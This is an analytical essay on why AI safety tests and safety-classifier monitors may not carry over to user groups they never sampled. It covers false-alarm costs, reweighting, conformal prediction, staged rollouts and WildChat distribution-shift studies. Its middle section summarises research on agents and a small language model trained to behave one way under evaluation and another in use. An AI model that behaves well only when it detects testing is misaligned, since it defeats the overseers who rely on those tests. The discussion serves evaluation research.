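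Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, monitored the whole stream of messages instead of judging each one. The method compares a safety classifier's scores on the most recent 100 or 200 messages with its scores on a reference sample of the same size. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is too wide. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change.

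One of the changes was to Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The monitor detected it after an average of 32 messages with one classifier and 94 with Llama Guard. But the Singlish prompts were harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so the harm, the language or both could have triggered the alarm. Leong gives no false-alarm rate for harmless Singlish or for any other language group.

The closest result concerns how people use a model. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on varied harmless messages, including code, fiction and longer conversations. It fell to 2.6% when Leong reset the threshold using similar traffic, much as the Swahili examples fixed the Mahalanobis detector. Most of the problem was with creative writing. The classifier had scored 62% of those prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed them before measuring the 23.4% rate, so fiction writers could face a higher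 rate.

When a new group of users arrives, an alarm on the whole stream of conversations has the advantage of prompting the company to investigate without delaying anyone's messages. But it might miss the arrival of Swahili speakers if it monitors only the guard's scores. If the guard scores Swahili conversations as low as harmless English ones, the distribution of scores will hardly change. An alarm that monitors the underlying features would be more likely to detect the new group.

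### What false alarms cost a group

Suppose the monitor with the unrepaired Mahalanobis detector handles 100,000 English conversations and 1,000 Swahili ones a day, all harmless. It flags 1,000 of the English conversations and 984 of the Swahili ones. Swahili speakers account for about 1% of the traffic and about half of the flags. The overall false-alarm rate is still under 2%, so a company that looked only at that rate could easily miss the problem.

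The harm to users depends on what happens when a conversation is flagged. Feng and colleagues suggest blocking the response or sending the conversation to the developer for review. Blocking would make the assistant almost useless in Swahili. With review, strangers would read nearly everything Swahili speakers write, including questions about their health or family, while English speakers would keep most of their privacy. If the developer also suspends accounts after several flags, ordinary use could get a Swahili speaker banned.

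False flags still accumulate across conversations after the repair. If flags are independent, an English speaker who has ten harmless conversations has about a 10% chance of at least one flag, compared with about 55% for a Swahili speaker with the repaired detector.

Feng and colleagues are right that the repair is easy for the developer, but the first Swahili-speaking users get worse service until it is made. Someone has to notice that the flags come from Swahili speakers, find a reviewer who reads Swahili, confirm that the conversations are harmless and update the detector. The company may have to repeat the process for other languages and dialects, and small groups may produce too few flags for anyone to notice a pattern. Groups without an obvious label, such as people who write violent fiction, are even harder to identify.

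Some groups face both false alarms and missed harm. Sabadin and colleagues found that the guard model PolyGuard flagged 69% of harmless Arabic statements in their test, more than in any other language. It also missed 16% of hateful Arabic statements that contained no slurs or insults, nearly three times its rate in any other language except Hindi. Such a filter would block more of Arabic speakers' ordinary messages and still protect them less from abuse.

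Sabadin and colleagues recommend that developers measure how a fix for false alarms affects the group's protection before considering the fix finished, and that they send uncertain cases to reviewers who speak the language. They calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, developers need about 200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is 20%. False alarms and missed harm must be measured separately, so the company would need about 200 harmless and 200 harmful conversations in Swahili.

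## What passing a test proves about a group that was not tested

Collecting hundreds of checked conversations from every new group is expensive, so a company would like to apply the results of tests it has already run to people it didn't test. A thought experiment shows why those results aren't enough on their own.

Suppose the company from the first example has tested its assistant with English-speaking adults and found no failures. Two very different models could have produced this record. Model A answers everybody well. Model B gives the same answers as A to English messages but fails whenever somebody writes in Portuguese. The company can try to work out from the record which model it has:

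1. Every test message was in English, and A and B are equally likely to give any particular answer to an English message.
2. If the conversations are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the separate conversations. Each of these is the same for A and B, so the product is too.
3. A record supports A over B only if it is more probable under A. This one is equally probable under both, so someone who gave B a 10% chance before comparing the two should still give it a 10% chance afterwards.
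4. Any rule for passing or failing a model has only this record to go on, so it passes B exactly as often as A.
5. A million more English conversations would change both probabilities by the same factor, so steps 3 and 4 would still hold.

The test does rule out many other models, such as those that often fail in English.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. The proof applies whenever a test covers only some interactions and two possible models agree on those but differ elsewhere. It covers deliberate deception, but it also applies if Model B is just bad at Portuguese and neither recognises the test nor hides anything.

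Santos-Grueiro also simulated hypothetical agents crossing a grid that contained lava and a bridge. Blue guardrails always surrounded the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in use. One agent avoided the lava with or without guardrails. Another took a safe path when it detected guardrails and a risky shortcut when it didn't. Each agent ran 100,000 times in each setting.

| | Failures in the test | Failures in use |
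|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava everywhere | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Depends on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second agent's eight test failures give an upper limit of about 0.014% on its failure rate at 95% confidence, and this limit is valid for layouts with guardrails. Without guardrails, the agent failed about 97% of the time, so including a few such layouts in the test would have revealed the problem.

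A real language model can switch its behaviour in a similar way. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to output one label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described ordinary use. With the original instructions, it gave the correct label on every new prompt. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions for ordinary use, the model gave the ordinary-use label only once in 1,440 attempts. A tester who roughly imitates the conditions of use may therefore miss how the model behaves under the real ones.

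### Rare cases and missing cases

*Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes bad cases that a test cannot reach from those it reaches only rarely. If the test cannot reach them, a safe and an unsafe model can produce identical test records, as A and B do. If each test episode reaches them with probability *ε*, the tester needs on the order of 1/*ε* episodes to have a reasonable chance of telling the models apart.

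If a fraction *ε* of episodes are bad, *m* independent test episodes all miss them with probability *(1 − ε)ᵐ*, which is about *e^(−mε)*. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*ε*. For *ε* = 0.001, Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that a tester needs 1,000 queries on average to find the first bad case, and 2,996 for a 95% chance of finding one.

Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurately anyone can estimate the failure rate in use. For example, suppose a self-driving car meets snow on 0.1% of its test drives, and a buyer drives only in snow. The car may be just as safe in snow as elsewhere, or its failure rate may be 50 percentage points higher there. After 1,000 random test drives, every method of estimating this buyer's risk has an average error of at least 4.6 percentage points in one of these two cases.

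What a test proves about a user group depends on how many of the test cases came from that group. If there are no failures in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Doctors call this the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. A review of drug safety methods, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age.

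| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000, the whole test | 0.03% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 100, a group that supplied 1% of the 10,000 | 3.0% |
| 0, a group that supplied none | 100% |

In the last row, the true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, because when no cases are tested, no failures are found, whatever the rate.

An untested group also weakens the limit for the release as a whole. If it makes up a share *q* of use, and the rest fail at a rate of at most *u*, the overall rate is at most

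*q × 1 + (1 − q) × u*.

With *q* = 5% and *u* = 0.1%, the worst-case overall failure rate is about 5.1%, nearly all of it from the untested group. A company that only had to keep the overall rate below 6% could meet its target without testing that group, even if the assistant failed every member of it.

### Reweighting the test results

To get a limit below 100%, the company has to assume something that connects the untested group to the tested one. Liu calls this a bridge assumption. One common version is that the untested group has the same kinds of conversation in different proportions, and that each kind fails as often as it did in the tested group.

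Suppose the test had 1,000 conversations. Of the 900 short ones, 9 failed (1%), and of the 100 long ones, 8 failed (8%), so the overall rate was 1.7%. The new group consists of students who work through homework with the assistant, and half of their conversations are long. The weight of each test conversation is its kind's share in the new group divided by its share in the test, which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for short ones and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for long ones. The estimate for the students is then

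*(9 × 0.56 + 8 × 5) / 1,000 = 4.5%*.

This estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 equally weighted conversations, because it depends heavily on the 100 long conversations. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is *(Σw)² / Σw²*, where *w* is the weight of each test conversation and the sums cover all of them. Here it gives 360. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been long, each would have a weight of 50 and the effective sample size would be about 40. If none had been long, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero, and the company would have no estimate for half of the students' conversations.

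That last case is a failure of overlap. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026), which deals with medical studies, states that overlap requires every person within each category to have had some chance of being represented in the study. The company can look for violations without judging any answers, by sorting the new group's conversations into kinds and checking whether any kinds are missing from the test. An out-of-distribution detector automates this search, although it misses new kinds that its features don't separate from those in the test.

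The second part of the assumption is harder to check. A fixed model responds to identical input with the same probabilities, whoever sends it, but the company's categories may be too broad to separate inputs that differ. If the long conversations in the test were about travel and the students' are about algebra, the 8% failure rate may not apply to the students. The standard for a good answer may also differ, as with emergency numbers. The company could find the difference in topic by sorting conversations more finely, but it could not detect a different standard from any amount of unjudged text.

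*Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) describes the same danger in medicine. When the standard of care changes, a model that predicts who benefits from a treatment may rank patients wrongly, even if the patients look much the same as before. If nobody can retrain the model, the paper recommends using it only for the kinds of patients for whom there is strong trial evidence.

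The two parts are also in tension. Narrower categories make it more plausible that the failure rate within each one is unchanged, but they leave more categories with no test cases. For example, if each category were the exact wording of a message, almost nothing a Brazilian wrote would have appeared in the English test.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, use reweighting when the people who rate an AI system's answers differ from its users. For example, fairly young crowdworkers may rate a healthcare chatbot whose users are older. The method predicts how the users would rate the answers, then corrects the prediction using its errors on the actual raters, reweighted to match the users. The result is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough, but both depend on similar people rating similar content the same way in both populations.

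### What unjudged conversations leave open

Once the Brazilian release begins, the company will have plenty of Portuguese conversations, but nobody will have checked the answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that such data can't establish a classifier's accuracy on a new population without further assumptions, even for someone who knows the tested population completely and the full distribution of inputs in the new one. Those assumptions have to be strong enough to determine the correct labels for the new inputs.

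An invented example shows the difficulty. A classifier marks a medical question as urgent if the message mentions pain. Reviewers have checked 1,000 test messages:

| | Mentions pain | Doesn't mention pain |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent** | 160 | 40 |
| **Not urgent** | 80 | 720 |

The classifier is wrong on 120 messages, or 12%. In the test, 24% of messages mentioned pain, and in a new group 45% do. At least two explanations fit:

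- People in the group mention pain more often, but a message that mentions it is no more or less likely to be urgent than before. This is covariate shift, and the error rate is 17.9%.
- Half of the group's messages are urgent, up from a fifth, and people word urgent and non-urgent messages as before. This is called label shift, and the error rate is 15%.

The unjudged messages would be the same under either explanation, so collecting more of them would not show which one is correct. Other explanations would give other error rates. For example, if the group used "pain" only as a figure of speech and described every real emergency in other words, the classifier would be wrong about every emergency and every message that mentions pain, so its error rate would be at least 45%.

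Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method that often works. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test inputs below it equals the known error rate, then uses the share of new inputs below the same threshold as the estimated error rate on those inputs. Across image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method relies on the model being less confident where it makes more mistakes, so a model that confidently tells British users to call 911 would appear accurate. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any other, must fail for some kinds of shift.

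### Conformal prediction when the inputs change

Conformal prediction gives each prediction a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, say 90%. In a simple version, a developer fits a model to part of the data, measures its errors on the rest, and finds the size that about 90% of the errors don't exceed. The range for each new prediction extends that far on either side. The guarantee holds for any data distribution, but only if the new case comes from the same population as the old ones.

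Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extend the guarantee to a population with a different mix of inputs. They weight each past error by how much more or less common its input is in the new population. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables, after deliberately changing the mix. Ordinary ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 82.2% of the time. The correct weights raised this to 90.8%. Weights estimated by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones gave 91.0%, and this method requires no judged cases from the new population.

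The method also accounts for weak overlap between the old and new populations by giving the new input its own share of the total weight and treating that share as an infinitely large error. Suppose there are 99 past cases with a weight of 1 each, and the new input has a weight of 12 because its kind is 12 times as common in the new population as in the old. Its share is 12/111, or 10.8%. This is more than the 10% of errors the method may ignore, so the range becomes infinite, which is correct because the data can't support a narrower one.

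The guarantee fails if the weights are wrong, if some new inputs had no chance of occurring before, or if the same input now has a different outcome. Unjudged data can help with the first two problems but can't reveal the third. Estimating weights is much harder for free text than for five numbers. The 90% is also an average over the whole new population, so the ranges may be right much less often for some of its members.

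### Assuming that two populations are close

The company could instead assume that the new group differs only slightly from the old one. The total variation distance between two populations is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event, so the chance that the assistant fails can't differ by more than that distance. If the tested group's limit is 0.3% and the distance is at most 0.02, the new group's limit is 2.3%.

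Unjudged messages can refute this assumption but cannot confirm it. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies which group a message came from 60% of the time on an equal mix of the two groups. The distance between the groups is then at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. If the classifier does no better than chance, a better one might still tell the groups apart. The distance must also account for differences in users' circumstances, since these help determine whether an answer is a failure.

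For the Brazilian release, a simple language check would be right almost every time. The distance is therefore close to 1, and the limit is close to 100%. Santos-Grueiro derives a similar limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between testing and use, *√(2I)*, where *I* is the information that the model's input carries about whether it is being tested or used. When the input fully reveals this, *I* is 0.69 and the limit is 1.18, which is no restriction because the distance can't exceed 1.

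### Knowing how the system works

Some products make a model like B impossible. If users can only choose from a menu of 50 options, and the company has tested every option many times, a Brazilian's choice reaches the model in the same form as an American's. Liu counts such structural restrictions among the possible bridge assumptions. The assumption would be false here if the product also sent the model the phone's language setting, and the company could discover that from its logs. But it couldn't tell from the logs that an option means something different to Brazilians.

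An assistant that accepts free text has no such restriction, so the company would have to examine the network itself. Srivastava analyses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal features and flags inputs that put the model into an unsafe mode. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe inputs, and the company wants to know the failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The company would need about 62,000 inputs from the new population and as many from the old, according to Srivastava's formula. That number is enough for a guarantee but may be far more than necessary. The company could measure the failure rate directly, with the same precision, by judging about 740 randomly chosen answers from the new population, according to a standard bound.

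Relying on the probe also assumes that it is accurate. If its developers measured its accuracy in English, they can't tell whether that accuracy holds in Portuguese from inputs that no one has judged. Santos-Grueiro adds that researchers do not yet have a reliable way to tell whether an internal feature reflects robustly good behaviour or a shortcut that works only under test conditions.

### The objection that all induction needs assumptions

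A critic may reply that the two-model argument proves too much, because it also applies to the group that was tested. Passing a test with English-speaking Americans doesn't logically guarantee that a model will work for them next week, since we can always imagine a model that starts to fail later. David Hume made this general point about induction in the eighteenth century, and people still learn from experience without such a guarantee.

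The critic is right that every inference from a sample needs assumptions, but some assumptions have much better support than others. For next week's Americans, the company has a random sample from nearly the same population, and it can compare failure rates from one week to the next. The English test provides no such support for the Brazilians, so it would have to come from elsewhere, such as the amount of Portuguese in the training data or the performance of earlier versions in Portuguese. With that kind of evidence, the company could reasonably think a total failure unlikely.

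Experience with other groups can also help, but less than one might expect. Suppose the company has released its assistant in ten other languages without serious trouble. If we treat these as a random sample of languages, the same formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the share of languages in which there would be serious trouble. The sample size is ten, even if each release involved a million conversations. But the languages probably aren't a random sample, because companies tend to start with those their models handle best.

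*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to regulation. It argues that defining a probability distribution over everything people might type doesn't justify a claim about future use, although it might for a narrow, fixed workflow. It says regulators should make developers state which populations, languages, tasks and model versions a claim covers, and provide evidence linking the tests to each. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) likewise requires a certificate to list its assumptions, and the certificate does not carry over to a different mix of tasks or a new model version.

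Writing the assumptions down also lets the company check some of them later. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) say software engineers can't confirm assumptions about a program's surroundings until those surroundings are fixed. They propose proving what they can in advance and monitoring the rest while the program runs. AIhub's *healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) separates assumptions about the task from those about the outcome. Developers can correct a wrong assumption about the task, such as that patients ask only one question, by building a better benchmark. They need experiments with real people to find out what patients do after reading an answer.

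### Releasing in stages

The direct solution is to let in a few members of the new group, check the answers they get, and expand only if the results are good. The company might choose Brazilian users at random, take one conversation from each, and have reviewers who know Portuguese and Brazilian conditions judge the answers. In the first stage, they could do this before the user receives anything. If any failure stops the expansion, a clean record supports these limits:

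| Brazilian conversations checked so far | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Model B would fail on the first conversation. A model that fails 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. The company can publish a limit at every stage without weakening the 95% confidence, because a model that gets through 300 conversations without failing has also gotten through the first 60.

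Medical researchers plan small trials this way. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, consider a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. That result is enough to justify a larger trial, but it gives little evidence about whether the treatment is safe.

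Planning a test around zero failures makes sense only if failures are very rare. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, if none of 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the researchers could have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases anyway, so they added comparison groups. The company could likewise compare its Brazilian users with its English-speaking users over the same weeks.

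One failure in 300 conversations raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%. If the company responds by checking more conversations until the figure looks acceptable, it has repeated chances to pass by luck, and the ordinary limit no longer has 95% confidence. Statisticians have developed "anytime-valid" methods that allow for this but need larger samples. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) gives a lower bound on the average number of cases that any such method needs. Applied to independent checks, it implies that certifying a failure rate below 1% takes an average of at least 298 conversations if the assistant never fails, and at least about 1,940 if it fails 0.5% of the time.

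Reviewers can also miss failures. If they notice only 80% of them, finding none in 300 conversations supports an upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate, instead of 1.0%. They may miss even more when the harm depends on something the user never mentioned or appears weeks later.

Used properly, 300 checked conversations greatly lower the overall limit calculated earlier. If Brazilians make up 5% of use and their limit is 1% instead of 100%, the overall limit falls from 5.1% to about 0.14%. We can be at least 90% confident in this new limit, because each of the two limits behind it has a 5% chance of being wrong.

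The certificate covers Brazilians like those the company invited. If it invited only volunteers, they may have more experience with AI than the people who join later, and a sample of adults provides no evidence about teenagers. A new version of the assistant needs a new sample. The company could get an early forecast by replaying the old Brazilian conversations through the new version, but it has those conversations only because of the first release.

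## Differences between user groups in a million ChatGPT conversations

Before the company invites its first Brazilian users, it can use existing chat logs to see how much groups of users differ. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) created *WildChat*, one of the largest public logs, by putting two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them without an account after agreeing twice to the collection and publication of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the chatbots had about a million conversations with users at 204,736 internet (IP) addresses. The published log gives the time, country and state of each conversation, along with a scrambled version of the IP address.

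Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used this log to test how well a model trained on some people's prompts answers other people's. Their method, called LENS, starts with about 479,000 different English prompts, each with the chatbot's first answer. They split these in three ways:

- **Time.** They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. A model trained on prompts up to one month has to answer prompts from a later one.
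- **User group.** They divided addresses into early, medium and late adopters, and into light, medium and heavy users. One of the nine combinations, late light users, had too few prompts, which left eight groups.
- **Location.** They used nine places with enough data: California, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Paris, Moscow, Krasnodar Krai in southern Russia, and Tokyo.

Pairing training prompts with test prompts from a different source gave 192 settings: 64 for time, 56 for user group and 72 for location. In each setting, a model fine-tuned on the training prompts is compared with an "oracle" fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. (Li and colleagues' oracle was a classifier with labelled examples, but this one is a chat model.) For example, a model trained on early light users and an oracle trained on late heavy users both answer 100 new prompts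 from late heavy users. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. The loss rate is the share of comparisons the oracle wins.

Seegmiller and Preum repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They report 81 models fine-tuned on 27 training sets, and 57,600 comparisons.

### How MAUVE compares two sets of prompts

A Mahalanobis detector scores one input at a time. To compare whole sets of prompts, Seegmiller and Preum mainly used MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed for comparing machine-written text with human writing. The calculation has four steps:

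1. Turn every prompt into a feature vector.
2. Sort the vectors from both sets into clusters of similar prompts.
3. Count what share of each set falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, *P* and *Q*.
4. Measure how far each histogram is from a mixture of the two, *R = λP + (1 − λ)Q*. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *KL(P‖R) = Σ P log(P/R)*, which is 0 when *P* and *R* are the same. As *λ* goes from 0 to 1, the points (*exp(−5 KL(Q‖R))*, *exp(−5 KL(P‖R))*) trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it.

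Identical histograms score 1. The mixture is necessary because the divergence between *P* and *Q* themselves is infinite if one set has a cluster that the other lacks.

To see what the values mean, suppose a share *s* of each group's prompts falls into clusters that only that group uses, and the two groups spread the rest over shared clusters in the same proportions. MAUVE is then 0.79 if *s* is 10%, 0.50 if it is 20%, 0.05 if it is 60%, and 0.004 if the groups have nothing in common. Most of the scale therefore corresponds to groups that largely overlap.

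The exact number depends on the clustering and on the scaling factor, here 5. Pillutla and colleagues found that changing these hardly affects which pairs score as more alike. Seegmiller and Preum used 1,000 texts per set, compared with 5,000 in Pillutla and colleagues' work. But random samples from the whole log still averaged 0.96, so sampling error can't explain much lower scores.

### Similar prompts and lopsided results

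The table gives averages over all settings and base models. The last column leaves out ties.

| | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied | Oracle's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% |

User groups are the most alike of the three as measured by MAUVE, yet their loss rate is almost as high as that for locations. They are also the most alike on two other measures, one based on features and one on shared wording, so the result doesn't depend on MAUVE alone.

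In the simple case above, a MAUVE of 0.61 means that about 16% of each group's prompts have no counterpart in the other group. Even if the model had lost on all of those, it would still have had to lose on most of the familiar-looking prompts to reach 87%. Real groups don't divide so neatly, but unfamiliar kinds of prompt can't explain a gap this large by themselves.

Prompts on the same topic can need different answers. One of the heavy users' templates in the log is a request for a very short reply to a message, with no introduction. A light user might ask for help with a similar message and welcome some explanation. A clustering method could easily group the two requests together, although a good answer to one would be a poor answer to the other. A company that concluded from a MAUVE of 0.61 that its new users carried little risk would be overlooking this difference.

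Distance is more useful for comparing shifts of the same kind. The longer the gap between the training and test months, the lower MAUVE was and the more often the model lost. Among locations, Tokyo and California were unusually similar, and the model trained on Tokyo lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian prompts, less than the average of 88%. But the MAUVE between them was 0.54, the same as the average for shifts over time, where the loss rate was 44%. A company that used its monthly data to predict loss rates from MAUVE would have badly underestimated how often the Tokyo model lost in California.

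### Checking the 87%

Part of the contrast with time comes from how Seegmiller and Preum built the oracles. They trained the user-group and location oracles only on the target's prompts, but trained the time oracle on a sample from every month up to the target. When the target is month 5 and the other model was trained on months 0 to 2, about half of the oracle's training prompts come from those early months, so neither model could have much of an advantage.

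The comparison between user groups and locations is fairer, but both loss rates are close to the maximum. GPT-4o judged which answer was better, not by how much, so training on the wrong location might reduce quality far more than training on the wrong user group and still produce almost the same loss rate. For the same reason, the 73% average loss that Seegmiller and Preum report across all settings is the share of contests lost, not the drop in quality.

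They tested every pair of user groups in both directions, and the results imply that the oracle's advantage comes from something its training set shares with the test prompts. If heavy users' prompts were simply better training data, the model trained on them would win on everyone's prompts. That model would be the oracle in one direction and the oracle's rival in the other, so the average loss rate could not exceed 50%.

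Repetition is one possible explanation. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied the English WildChat conversations that asked for fiction, about a third of the total. Two per cent of the users produced over 80% of these conversations, and the heaviest users repeated nearly identical prompts 69% of the time. One person started almost the same story thousands of times. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates and kept the oracle's training prompts separate from the test prompts, but the same person's prompts could appear in both sets. Someone who wrote 5% of a group's prompts would supply about 500 of the oracle's 10,000 training prompts and 5 of the 100 test prompts. If that person repeated nearly identical prompts, the oracle would have been trained on near-copies of those five, along with ChatGPT's answers.

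Repetition probably can't explain the oracle's whole lead, though. Even if 60% of the test prompts had near-copies in its training set and the oracle won on all of them, it would still have to win about two thirds of the remaining comparisons to reach 87%. Its rival would have to win fewer than one in twenty of those.

A result this one-sided is surprising for models that share a base and learned from the same chatbots. Zhao and colleagues compared a model trained on WildChat with Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on other conversations. With GPT-4 as the judge, 49% of the comparisons were ties. They used different questions, so their result is only a rough guide. Still, it would be odd if training on two parts of one log produced models that differed more than models trained on two separate logs.

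A control could help explain this. Seegmiller and Preum could train two models on separate random samples of the same group's prompts and have the judge compare them. Each should win about equally often. They ran such a baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rate. They could also split each group by person, so that the oracle never trains on anyone whose prompts are in the test. This would be closer to a company's situation, since most of its future users will be people whose prompts it doesn't have yet.

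Using GPT-4o as the judge adds some uncertainty. It may favour answers that resemble those of other OpenAI models, and the oracle had learned to imitate such answers on this kind of prompt. GPT-4o was instructed to ignore the order of the two answers, but Seegmiller and Preum don't report swapping them. A strong preference for one position would probably have shown up in the time results too, which were fairly even.

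The user groups are also imprecise because they consist of IP addresses. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. A heavy user whose address keeps changing can look like several light users or a late adopter, and people who share an office network can look like one heavy user. Such errors mix the groups, which should make them more alike and lower the loss rate, so they don't explain why it was so high.

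Some of the difference between locations may be a difference in language. Seegmiller and Preum kept only conversations labelled as English, but one of their Paris examples is a request in French for help with technical documentation. French may still be rare in the data, because they drew their examples from the prompts least typical of the training location. Some of the difference may also come from a few prolific users. Their two examples of typical Pennsylvania prompts both ask for scripts about American college sport, and the same person may have written both.

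The models tested were base models that learned to hold a conversation from 5,000 or 10,000 prompts. In the user-group and location tests, those prompts all came from one group. A commercial assistant trains on a much wider range of conversations, so it should depend less on any one group's habits. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones, but the range of sizes tested is too narrow to predict how a leading model would behave.

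### Missing from training and missing from testing

The company's Brazilian users were missing from its tests, whereas LENS measures what happens when a group is missing from fine-tuning. A group missing from one is often missing from the other, because a company may draw both its training and its test conversations from its existing users. But a model may have been trained on many Portuguese conversations that its testers never looked at.

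Testing with one user group can lead a company to choose the wrong model for another. Suppose a company has two candidate models, one trained on early adopters' prompts and the other on late adopters', and tests both only with early adopters. If the LENS averages held, the first model would win about 87% of the comparisons, and the company would release it. With late adopters, the second model would have won by a similar margin.

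The results don't show that a broadly trained assistant will fail people who were absent from its tests. They also don't give a failure rate for any group, because choosing the better of two answers doesn't establish whether either is good or correct. They provide little evidence about safety, because Seegmiller and Preum used a version of WildChat without its toxic conversations and asked the judge mainly about helpfulness and quality.

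*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) comes closer to the company's question because it compares different people using the same product. It covers about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, and a language model labeled whether each conversation completed the user's task. People who used Copilot on at least 26 days had higher completion rates than those who used it on ten days or fewer. The difference was 19 percentage points for summaries, 15 for translations and conversions, and 4 for looking up facts, but heavy users did 5 points worse at finding websites. A test that recruited only heavy users would therefore have overstated how well Copilot did most tasks for casual users.

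The labels are weak evidence, however. When Hicke and Tomlinson labelled a sample of WildChat conversations themselves, they agreed with each other only 62% of the time. The language model often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user hadn't asked for anything definite, for example when someone typed only "Hi". Heavy users may simply make more definite requests.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat users as a whole resemble Copilot's heaviest users in what they ask for, so even a "light user" in LENS may be unlike an ordinary casual user. This could also affect developers' forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour when they replay WildChat conversations to make them.

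### Who appears in public chat data

*Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, September 2026) examined the languages in another public log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which contains a million conversations between about 210,000 users and 25 models. The log comes from the project behind Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. The paper compared the languages of 600 conversations from the log with estimates of the languages used by the world's internet users.

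| Language | Conversations in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated share of internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 458 | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| Chinese | 11 | 1.8% | 19.4% |
| Spanish | 10 | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Arabic | 1 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 1 | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Indonesian | 1 | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Zahra and colleagues call the sample stratified, meaning they divided the log into categories and drew from each, but they don't name the categories. If language was one of them, the language shares could reflect the researchers' choices rather than the log. The English figure is probably about right, because Zhao and colleagues had separately found that English made up 78% of the exchanges in the same log. (In WildChat it was 53%.) Every conversation already had an automatic language label, so Zahra and colleagues could have counted the languages in all million conversations instead of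 using a sample.

The figures for internet users are harder to check. Zahra and colleagues attribute them to the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union, but their reference list includes the website Internet World Stats and nothing from the agency itself. They acknowledge that such estimates are disputed. The comparison is also between conversations and people, so someone who chats every day counts many times in the log. Many people whose first language isn't English may also write to a chatbot in English. The log clearly contains far too much English to represent the world's internet users, but the gap of 50 percentage points is only approximate.

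Zahra and colleagues' count does not fully support their conclusion that Chatbot Arena ranks models by what English-speaking early adopters prefer. Most of the conversations in the log are with Vicuna, the site's default model at the time, which suggests that many were ordinary chats rather than the blind comparisons behind the ranking. The count also can't show whether speakers of other languages would rank the models differently, which would require comparing votes by language.

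When a company tests its assistant on a particular group, the number of conversations from that group matters more than their share of the log. One Arabic conversation in 600 is too few for a test, but the same share of a million would be about 1,700, though an estimate based on one conversation is very rough. That is well above 300, the number of cases without a failure that would support a failure rate of at most 1%.

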